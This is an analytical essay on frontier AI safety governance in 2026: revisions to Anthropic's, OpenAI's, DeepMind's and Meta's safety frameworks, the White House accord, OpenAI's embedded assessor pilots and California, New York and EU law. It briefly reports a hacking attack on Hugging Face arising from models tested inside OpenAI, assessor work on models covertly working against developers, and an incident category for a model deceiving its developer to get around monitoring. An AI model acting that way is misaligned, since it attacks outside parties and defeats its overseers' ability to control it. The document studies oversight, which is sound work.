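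The more solid gains are in outside scrutiny. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust powers over outside reviews, and version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose the existence of every redaction in a public Risk Report, as it had already done in its previous report.

Two other changes went the opposite way. Version 3.0 gave all staff with regular clearance the full Risk Reports, whereas version 3.4 guarantees them to only 200 employees and gives the rest a minimally redacted copy. Anthropic says some information is too sensitive to share widely in a growing company. This is plausible, but the policy relies on employees with the full text to object if the public version hides too much, and fewer people can now do so. Anthropic also dropped the requirement for separate internal reviewers, probably in version 3.1. In that version's changelog, Anthropic lists a change to "how we use internal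 feedback" and describes the revisions as mostly clarifications.

Anthropic also rewrote the AI research threshold twice. Version 3.1 compared the pace of progress with what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Version 3.4 requires progress to be twice as fast as both that expected pace and the fastest sustained pace before AI made much difference. A model that only offsets a slowdown from other causes would no longer meet the threshold. Anthropic said it wanted to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement. The new wording fits that aim better, but it makes the threshold harder to reach.

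*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in a stock market filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, states that this model had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain".

Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's direction. The statements also show what the revisions changed. Under version 2.2, an uncertain assessment could have been enough to treat Mythos 5.2 as over the threshold. Under version 3.4, the company can meet the threshold even if none of its released models counts as "highly capable", the label that triggers mandatory outside review.

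The promise to delay is also unlikely to apply. It covers a highly capable model that Anthropic will "imminently develop", but only if the company has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the same month, OpenAI released a model that it rated High for AI self-improvement, so such evidence would be hard to find.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, covered cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI rated a model's risk in each area as Low, Medium, High or Critical. It could release the model only if the risk was Medium or lower after safeguards, and could continue developing it only if the risk was High or lower.

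The April 2025 version kept only the High and Critical levels, and OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the framework. The company said it would address persuasion through its usage policies and its rules for model behavior. Persuasion is therefore best marked as "moved", although the documents it moved to have no capability threshold or evaluation gate. It fits OpenAI's new criteria poorly because its harms are usually gradual and hard to measure. But OpenAI wrote those criteria in the same revision, so they explain the removal but don't independently justify it.

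A less obvious effect of dropping the lower levels is that OpenAI's public scale no longer shows how close a model is to a threshold. In 2024, OpenAI rated its o1 model Medium for persuasion and for CBRN weapons, so the public could see that both risks were rising. A model at the same level would now only be below High. Commitment II calls for companies to monitor how close their models are to a threshold, and OpenAI can still do so internally.

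In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it relax its safeguards after a competitor releases a dangerous model. Its conditions are stricter than Anthropic's for continuing development when there are many competitors, because OpenAI must remain more protective than the competitor. However, this requirement would be easy to meet if the competitor had almost no safeguards.

OpenAI announced another rewrite in August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, but does not appear to have published it by early December. In November, it was still using the High and Critical levels to rate GPT-6.2 Astra. Meanwhile, it has introduced important rules through blog posts and system cards, including the monitoring of training runs and the alignment requirements that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. This may satisfy the Seoul condition on transparency, but the framework no longer describes how the company makes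 decisions.

When the new version appears, the four clauses most worth comparing will be the halt at the Critical level, the safeguards that end the halt, the alignment requirements and the exception for competitors. If OpenAI leaves the new alignment requirements out of that version, it could later drop them without revising its framework.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind revised its framework to cover more dangers but removed some procedural detail. In the first version, from May 2024, the company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of further training. It now tests each new frontier model before the first external release and repeats the assessment when a later version has improved enough. This ties testing to the releases that matter to the public, but outsiders can no longer use a fixed interval to spot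 a late test.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework, five months after OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own. The two risks overlap enough, though not completely, to weaken any claim that the science was settled. Google DeepMind later added the lower "tracked" levels, which was again the opposite of OpenAI's change.

Future of Life Institute reviewers complained that Meta had weakened an earlier pledge to pause. The baseline for judging that complaint is Meta's first framework, published in February 2025. Meta's definition of critical risk covers only a model that would "uniquely enable" one of the company's catastrophic scenarios, so a Meta model might not count if a competitor's model already enabled the same attack.

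### Whether a promise can depend on competitors

All four companies now let competitors affect what they do about a dangerous model.

| Company | When a competitor matters | What still limits the company |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its promise to delay applies only if it has a clear lead or all relevant competitors have strong safeguards | Public analysis of the risk; approval by the board and Trust if the comparison is important |
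| OpenAI | A competitor releases a High-risk system without comparable safeguards | Public notice, no meaningful increase in overall risk, and better protection than the competitor |
| Google DeepMind | An equally capable public model has weaker safeguards | A governance body must still accept the residual risk |
| Meta, 2025 text | A competitor's model already enables the same catastrophe | Its rules for lower levels of risk |

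These provisions all came after the Seoul summit, except for Anthropic's 2023 emergency exception. Google DeepMind stated the principle most plainly in February 2025, when it described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted them too.

Commitment IV contains no condition about what competitors do. The companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, which under commitment II concern severe risks posed by the company's own model. A competitor's recklessness does not reduce those risks, so on the natural reading, a company breaks commitment IV if it goes ahead with a model whose risks exceed its thresholds because others are doing the same.

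The Seoul text lets each company choose its own thresholds, so a company could define them by marginal risk, as Meta partly did. A model's risk would then fall below the threshold whenever a competitor's model was equally dangerous. This would satisfy the wording of the text but not its purpose, because two companies could each cite the other's model as a reason to release their own.

The other argument relies on the preamble, which lets companies change their approach if they explain why. That permission refers to the evolving state of the science. Anthropic's point about ambiguous tests fits that wording well, but its points about competitors and slow governments do not, because they concern incentives and politics. A generous reader could still accept the change, since the preamble applies to all eight commitments and Anthropic did publish its reasons.

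My marks for version 3.0 would therefore differ by clause.

Anthropic kept to the Seoul text on openness, but it replaced a promise on stopping that matched commitment IV with one that falls short of it. It would actually breach the commitment only if it went ahead with a model whose residual risk it had judged intolerable. The August Risk Report argues that expected harm from known misalignment is low, so for that risk, at least, the company did not need to rely on its competitors' conduct.

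Risk Reports could make a future breach of commitment IV easier to prove. If Anthropic reports a high absolute risk and continues because others are just as dangerous, the report will be evidence of the conflict.

The collective-action argument might still justify the change, regardless of what the Seoul text requires. It depends on how competitors respond to a pause. Suppose five developers each add one percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. If one pauses and the others don't change, the total falls from five points to four. The pause makes the world less safe only if it raises the risk from each of the other four by more than a quarter of a point, perhaps because they lose the research and example of a careful competitor. That could happen, but Anthropic asserts it without giving an estimate.

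The Centre for the Governance of AI gave the rewrite qualified support. That position is defensible because a promise a company expects to abandon under pressure gives false comfort, and detailed reports are more useful than a rule nobody believes. But the reports inform the public about a danger without limiting it.

Critics think Anthropic broke its promise to pause. The company already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and a commitment to stop is most valuable when stopping is hard. Anthropic also benefits from its reputation for caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice. He does not say that the promise to pause was one such practice, but anyone who joined because of it has a fair complaint.

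### Proposals for shared limits

If competition is the obstacle to pausing, a limit on all the leading developers would remove that obstacle. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up. It proposed placing evaluators inside companies, having democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace, and coordinating with China while continuing export controls.

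In November, Amodei turned this into five principles for US legislation. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. The law would also set speed limits meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself without human guidance. It would regulate the overall pace of frontier AI development as well. According to РБК's *Глава Anthropic Дарио Амодеи назвал пять принципов для «ограничения скорости» самосовершенствования ИИ* (2026), Amodei called for a mandatory pause of 60 to 90 days after a company trains a new frontier model.

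Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait for itself. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company will, as an experiment, wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research to improve future models' capabilities. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure model weights and improve alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

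The delay is evidence against the strongest form of Anthropic's argument, since the company evidently thought it could slow down alone without unacceptable consequences. It is weaker evidence about an open-ended pause, which could set the company back by far more than six weeks. Anthropic was also moving quickly before the delay. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in early November that the company was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier.

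The Responsible Scaling Policy requires neither the waiting period nor the delay. On 2 December, Anthropic still listed version 3.4, from July, as current. Amodei hopes to formalise the new practices over time. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. This resembles the old promise, but it appears in an essay, which the company can disregard without revising its policy.

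Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports several of Amodei's proposals but doubts the strategy behind them. Amodei argues that a leading company can influence others to adopt better practices. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic speeds up the race by competing in it, and that even the best current practice is "woefully inadequate". If Mowshowitz is right, getting every company to match Anthropic would not make the risk acceptable.

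Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI also wants to pace development. OpenAI proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run. This would give every developer the same checkpoint. Unless someone had the authority to reject poor documentation, however, it would slow only the companies that produced it late or could not produce it. A fixed waiting period is easier to verify, but it delays safe models as long as dangerous ones.

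A law or an agreement could also restore part of Anthropic's old promise. If either one gave the company strong evidence that all its leading competitors could contain catastrophic risk, Anthropic's policy would require it to match them, and to delay its highly capable models until it did.

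## Following the 2026 White House accord into outside assessments

The Seoul commitments mostly let each company decide how much outsiders learn about whether it follows the safety framework it wrote. Under commitment VII, signatories are publicly transparent about their work, subject to exceptions they apply themselves. Under commitment VIII, they explain how, "if at all", outsiders help check that work.

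The White House accord of September 2026 contains a stronger promise, because each company that signed it agreed to have an outsider assess its controls. OpenAI has since agreed terms with four outside organisations, and enough of those terms are public to compare them with what it promised.

### What the six companies signed

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", "super intelligence" being his preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia.

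The accord is between one government and six companies, so it is not a multilateral agreement between states. All six companies had already signed the Seoul commitments and published a framework. Amazon and Microsoft had also done both, but they are not among the six.

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the text, which gives each company four "layers of controls and audits":

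1. The company runs internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. The controls must also ensure that models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended" and that the company fixes any problems.
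3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees this work and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside assessors.

The accord is firmer than the Seoul text in two places. Its third layer omits Seoul's "if at all", so a company that involves no outsiders breaks its promise. Its first layer covers training without the qualifier "as appropriate", which weakens the same duty in Seoul's commitment I. The attack on Hugging Face two months earlier probably influenced the clause about hacking.

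The accord is weaker in other ways. Commitment VIII covers outside assessment of whether a framework is adequate, whereas an auditor under the accord assesses only whether the controls work as the company intended. Suppose the maker of the biology model had intended its filter to stop 95 of every 100 attacks, and testers beat it three times in 100. The auditor could truthfully report that the filter works as intended, even if a virologist would consider three successes far too many. The third layer also does not require companies to publish the assessment, so a company could keep this promise without the public learning anything from it. None of the four layers sets a level of risk at which a company must stop.

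Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. He also told reporters that it is very hard for someone from outside to get into such complex models, although the accord depends partly on outsiders doing so. Zuckerberg described the accord as a start.

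Commentators disagreed about whether self-regulation can work. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but says it leaves other questions unanswered. Duball reports that Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) drew the same lesson from OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, so he sees many of the cases where self-policing has gone wrong and probably few where it has worked.

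### From Altman's pledge to the November agreements

Outside testing began before 2026. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* says the company has supported independent tests of early model versions before release since the launch of GPT-4. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of abilities such as offensive hacking and planning laboratory work.

Months before the accord, four of its six signatories had also let an outsider examine the company as well as its models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. They also supplied non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose, and METR then wrote a public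 report.

The Hugging Face attack in July strengthened the case for going further. On the day of the signing, Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, published *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). The paper argued that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the attack, which arose much earlier in development. Testing only the finished product also misses the damage a model can do inside a company long before release, and the many risks that depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model.

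Apollo Research had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, and OpenAI took it on seven weeks later. Its argument still fits the facts, since the attack came from models being tested inside OpenAI. But being inside the company would not have been enough, because OpenAI's own staff saw an alert in June and let the evaluation continue. An embedded assessor would have helped only by judging that alert differently and getting the concern to someone who could stop the test.

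The promise to let assessors in came before the accord. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic pledged to have independent embedded evaluators with employee-level access, and Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same, offering "employee-like access" to internal company systems. OpenAI's pledge was a statement by its chief executive rather than a clause in its Preparedness Framework.

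Ten days later, OpenAI published its priorities and principles for outside assessors (summarised in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The document described the assessors' work more specifically than the pledge had. Assessors would examine OpenAI's safety cases for training, evaluation, internal deployment and release, and check whether staff had followed the conditions in them. OpenAI wrote that access should let assessors "challenge our assumptions" and reach their own conclusions. It also added conditions that gave developers time to fix problems before an assessor published them and allowed developers to request redactions.

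The accord followed a week later. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that the agreements fulfil the accord, as OpenAI says they do, but notes that the company did not mention Altman's pledge. The omission matters because the accord requires an independent assessment but lets the company decide what access to give, so OpenAI was judging itself by the easier of its two promises.

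OpenAI had promised embedded assessors and published principles for their work before anyone signed the accord, which also limits what the accord can have caused. It may have made the plan harder to drop or sped up the agreements, but Anthropic's pledge and the July attack better explain where the plan came from.

### Comparing the pledge with the terms

Apollo Research is examining whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and has a preliminary agreement to assess the company's monitoring again. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, is reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to judge whether its models are aligned. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), is helping to monitor and debug training.

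Two of the assessors describe the terms most fully, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table compares these terms with what an ordinary employee would usually have.

| Term | Ordinary employee | Embedded assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Length | No fixed end | Apollo Research: four months. Transluce: six weeks from early December |
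| Staff | Hired by the company | Apollo Research: a team of six. Transluce: staff whom OpenAI must approve |
| Models and records | Whatever the job requires | Apollo Research: selected models, training data and monitoring records. Transluce: a handful of models, with selected tests and transcripts |
| Contact with staff | Any colleague, and the internal messaging system | Apollo Research: employees approved in advance, with others going through OpenAI. No assessor can read internal messages |
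| Use of employees' statements | Usually none outside the company | Apollo Research: only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or the assessor can establish it independently |
| Redaction | Not applicable | Both: OpenAI may request it for confidential information |
| Publication | Usually only with permission | Apollo Research: two reports. Transluce: a report under its own editorial control, without results on internal-only models |
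| Disputes | Managers and reporting channels | Transluce: its contact at OpenAI, then executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee |

The assessors clearly have less time, less access and fewer conversations than an employee, but they have more freedom to publish, since a typical employee cannot publish a critical report about the company at all. "Employee-like access" therefore does not fully describe what an assessor needs. An assessor who could read everything but not publish would be useful to OpenAI without giving the public any evidence.

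The limit on internal-only models may most undermine the assessment's purpose. Transluce can test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but its public report can cover only released models. The main argument for embedding assessors is that some dangers arise before release, and Transluce cannot publish its findings about those dangers. The Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete, unredacted report, so such findings would at least reach the directors who oversee OpenAI's safety decisions.

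The rule on employees' statements is easier to defend. Suppose an engineer tells an assessor that the company cut short its tests of the biology model's filter. The engineer could be mistaken or repeating gossip. Requiring the company's confirmation prevents the assessor from publishing a rumour as a finding, but it also lets the company withhold confirmation because the fact is embarrassing. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research can then report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions, but readers would not know what information was missing.

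OpenAI's right to request redactions has similar limits. It may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Both assessors can explain publicly how redactions affected their conclusions. Transluce will also report which additional access it requested and whether OpenAI approved or refused it. This is one of the most useful terms in either agreement because readers can treat a refusal as evidence.

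METR appears to have more freedom within a narrower subject. OpenAI chose the training run, but METR decides what to prioritise within that run and can repeat its searches and experiments as it learns more. It can look for failures that the company's tests and monitors missed. But if the worst behaviour occurred in a smaller run, METR's first assessment would not cover it.

Goodfire's agreement fits the accord least well. The results are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, although Goodfire also plans to publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The work may make the models safer, but improving a training run doesn't tell outsiders whether the company controls it adequately.

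### The critics and OpenAI's reply

AI safety researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations really seemed able to talk to employees. She considers interviews important because employees "help you find your blind spots".

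Von Arx also objected that no assessor can read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. This is a serious gap because informal messages often record what people knew and when. The strongest evidence about the warnings OpenAI's executives received before July came from internal emails, which the New York Times obtained without the company's help. An assessor who sees only test results and formal documents could miss a similar warning.

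The rule about approved employees has another drawback. If an employee who is not on the list approaches Apollo Research, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee with a complaint about a manager might reasonably decide to keep quiet, especially after OpenAI dismissed a researcher who says he was fired for how he communicated with METR. A clear list protects the employees on it, who know they may talk, but does little for someone whose concern nobody anticipated.

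Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for choosing credible organisations and voluntarily starting valuable work, but concludes that the pilot does not meet Altman's commitment. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable. The most persuasive criticism probably comes from Transluce, which had an incentive to describe the arrangement generously because it hopes to return for a broader assessment in early 2027. It still writes that its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access.

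OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and ask the company to confirm things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, said OpenAI was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

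The lack of standards is a fair reason to begin with a pilot. It is a weaker reason to stop assessors from reading messages, since OpenAI could have allowed that for the single team or training run under review. Confidentiality is a better reason for that restriction, although OpenAI's statement to NPR did not rely on it. METR, for example, has held private information from four competing developers, and any of them would want limits on what METR's staff could see and take with them.

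OpenAI's pilot does not provide the access Altman pledged, as one of its own assessors has confirmed. A broader second phase could still fulfil the pledge, so it is not known whether OpenAI has abandoned it. Transluce says it and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with "broader and deeper embedded access", but they have not settled the details.

### Who makes an assessor independent

All six signatories promised an "independent" external assessor, but the third layer does not define the word. An assessor can depend on a company for money, access or future work, and each kind of dependence needs a different remedy.

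Transluce avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing payment from OpenAI for itself and its staff, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. This arrangement would be hard to repeat across every developer, because somebody has to pay for a team that spends months inside a company. A system that relies on unpaid work will have few assessors and short assessments.

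Access is harder to separate from the company. OpenAI screens Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which are legitimate concerns. But a company that can veto individuals could also exclude a difficult critic, and an organisation that wants to return has an incentive to propose people the company will accept. Publishing the number of rejected candidates, with general reasons, would make such exclusions harder to hide.

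A third problem is that an assessor's client may also be a potential buyer. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but a future offer could still depend on the relationship. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which are the right tools if the periods are long enough.

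Organisations that sell or hope to sell assessments also have a commercial interest in what they tell the public. A rule requiring embedded assessors would create demand for their services, and a demanding standard could keep out cheaper competitors. Apollo Research offers a monitoring product as well, so it could gain from customers who want to pass an audit. These interests don't make its argument about early testing wrong, but they are a reason to give more weight to the parts that others can check, such as the date of the July attack, than to its judgement of how much auditing the industry needs.

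Standards would leave less room for such judgements. The AI Evaluator Forum has published one, AEF-1, which sets out minimum operating conditions for outside evaluators. Transluce will use it to document the conditions it worked under at OpenAI. If the other assessors did the same, readers could compare the four agreements without piecing the terms together from separate announcements. But a standard written by evaluators would naturally protect them, and developers can decline to use it.

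OpenAI's September principles come from the opposite side, the developer's. A developer knows its own systems, but it should not decide alone how an auditor examines them. Londono describes the accord as a path to self-regulation, which suggests a compromise in which companies agree on common rules through an industry standards body. This could stop each company from choosing the terms that suit it best.

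Such a body would be useful only if it settled the questions that the OpenAI pilot has exposed: which records an assessor must see, whether employees can speak without the company's knowledge, when a company may demand a redaction, and who receives the full report. It would also need members who are not developers. If the six signatories alone wrote the rules, each would have a reason to agree to no more access than the least willing of them would accept.

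Financial auditing offers a partial model. Listed companies pay their auditors, but in the United States a separate board sets the auditing standards and inspects the audit firms. An AI standards body could do the same for outside assessors. Its task would be harder, because accountants broadly agree on how to verify a bank balance, while researchers are still working out how to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities.

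### What the other signatories have to show by January

Anthropic has the most evidence of outside assessment after OpenAI. It was the first to pledge employee-level access, and NPR cites a recent METR report on how Anthropic uses AI to speed up model development. That report raised concern about how close leading companies are to having AI build its successors without human help, and led to calls for regulation. A report that creates problems for the company that allowed it is better evidence of independence than a favourable one would be. Anthropic's framework also provides for outside reviews of its procedures and some Risk Reports. These reviews would fit the third layer more closely if they tested whether the safeguards work.

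Google and Meta took part in METR's early-2026 exercise, which shows that both were willing to share internal models with an outsider. Because the exercise preceded the accord, it cannot show what either company did in response to the accord. Nvidia and xAI did not take part. Answering the five questions from earlier sections requires evidence dated after 29 September. The first test common to all four companies is a set of deadlines that the White House announced on 3 December.

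The original accord had no dates. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's report that the administration's AI task force and company leaders had agreed on deadlines for its four central goals. The White House published the deadlines that evening on an X account. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) lists five tasks. The last column gives the least a company could do and still claim to have completed each task.

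| Deadline | Task | Least that would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | A team of any size |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | A signed agreement, before any audit begins |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | A published plan with distant dates |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | Standards the company wrote and kept private |
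| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check compliance | A genuine attempt to arrange the meeting |

Stan lists SpaceX where the September reports list xAI. Musk runs both companies, so the two names probably refer to the same signatory, but anyone recording compliance should note which company makes each announcement.

The dates are an improvement because, on 1 January, outsiders can ask each company to name its auditor and show its roadmap, and a refusal to name anyone would be informative. The task force is better placed than the public to ask for proof, since it has a chair, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, and its leaders attended the meeting that set the deadlines. But the tasks remain voluntary, and no deadline requires the auditors to finish their work. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, agree to a start date in 2028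 and still meet the deadline.

The White House's new word, "hire", also causes a small problem for OpenAI because it suggests a paid contract. In the accord, companies promised to "partner" with an auditor or evaluator, which clearly covers an unpaid organisation such as Transluce. It would be unfair to mark OpenAI down because an assessor refused its money. A better test is whether the assessor has a written agreement, a defined task and enough access to contradict the company.

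OpenAI's schedule allows a more demanding test of whether the third and fourth layers of the accord work together. If Transluce starts in early December as planned, its six weeks will end in mid-January, about two weeks before the board's Safety and Security Committee is due to meet. The committee could therefore have at least preliminary findings when it reviews compliance, although Apollo Research's four months will run past that date. The committee could show that the two layers were working together by publishing a note that states which findings it had received, which problems it told management to fix and by when.

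## Legal duties that build on the voluntary frameworks

Companies face no fine for breaking a promise made at Seoul or missing a deadline under the White House accord. Since January 2026, though, California has been able to fine large developers that don't follow their own safety frameworks. The EU can impose much larger fines under its AI Act, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### How the framework became law

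Before SB 53, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them, undergo annual outside audits and be able to shut them down promptly, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts, who reported in June 2025. Lawmakers wrote SB 53 to carry out the group's recommendations. In its analysis, the legislature described the bill as taking a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first American law on frontier AI safety.

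In the findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature wrote that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" published frameworks as a best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. The Legislature therefore made the practice compulsory. It credited the developers and did not mention Seoul, though the Seoul deadline may have helped indirectly by increasing the number of companies with a framework.

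New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. The governor signed it that December after negotiating an amendment, which became law on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced much of the bill's text with California's, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. Illinois has since enacted a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

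The EU's AI Act instead places duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and a code of practice from July 2025 describes how to meet them. According to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, signatories commit in the code's safety chapter to creating, implementing and updating a framework that keeps systemic risks acceptable. Signing is voluntary, but providers that do not sign must still obey the Act and can demonstrate compliance in another way.

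| | EU code, safety chapter | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Providers of models with systemic risk, which the AI Act presumes above 10^25 training operations | Developers of models above 10^26 training operations; most duties apply only to those with annual revenue over $500 million | The same size tests, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
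| Dates | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Enforcer | European Commission | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

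The EU can fine companies only for breaking the Act, because the code is voluntary. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. California's maximum fine is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that has to publish a framework, and a far smaller share for OpenAI or Google. A single fine of that size would not deter a company from an important launch, although several violations could add up and a public finding might harm the company more than the fine.

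### Three Seoul duties in legal form

Three of the Seoul duties have a counterpart in each of these texts.

| Seoul duty | EU code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | The AI Office receives the framework; the public may see only a summary | On the company's website, covering how it "approaches" ten subjects | On the website, covering "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten |
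| Follow it | Signatories commit to implementing it | The company must "comply with" it | The same |
| Report on it | A report on each covered model, with updates | A public report no later than the model's release; summaries of risks from internal use to the state, normally every three months | The same, but the state office must agree to any other schedule |

The ten subjects include thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights, outside assessment, internal governance and the risks of internal use. The requirement on internal use goes further than the Seoul text. But a developer could meet the requirement on outside assessment by explaining that it uses no outside assessors, much as it could under commitment VIII.

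SB 53 also settles whether an experimental public release counts as deployment, which the Seoul text left open. Google defended its late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro by calling the public release experimental. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, except when access is mainly for development or evaluation. An "experimental" public release of a model above the computing threshold would therefore now require a report on the same day, and a system card can serve as that report.

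Neither state turned commitment IV into law. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a developer to describe how it reviews risks and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model, but neither requires it to stop if the risks are too high.

### What a legal duty adds

Suppose the maker of the biology model writes its limit of one successful attack in 100 into its legal framework, then releases the model after testers succeed three times. Critics could point out the breach under the Seoul commitments, but under SB 53 the attorney general could sue for a penalty without proving the model dangerous, because departing from the framework is itself a violation.

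Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If they redact a document, they must describe and justify the redaction as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. An investigator could later check whether the developer had redacted a trade secret or an embarrassing test result.

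**Incident reports.** California requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. In New York, the limit will be 72 hours from when the developer has good reason to believe one has occurred. Both states allow only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay.

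The states' definition of an incident is narrow. Three of its four categories require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face caused no known deaths or injuries, so OpenAI's duty to report it probably depended on the fourth category. A hacking test that goes wrong does not fit that category neatly, and the company makes the first judgement about whether it qualifies.

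The reports are also confidential. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives them, will publish anonymised totals each year from January 2027. Those totals could show whether companies report any incidents, but not which companies had them.

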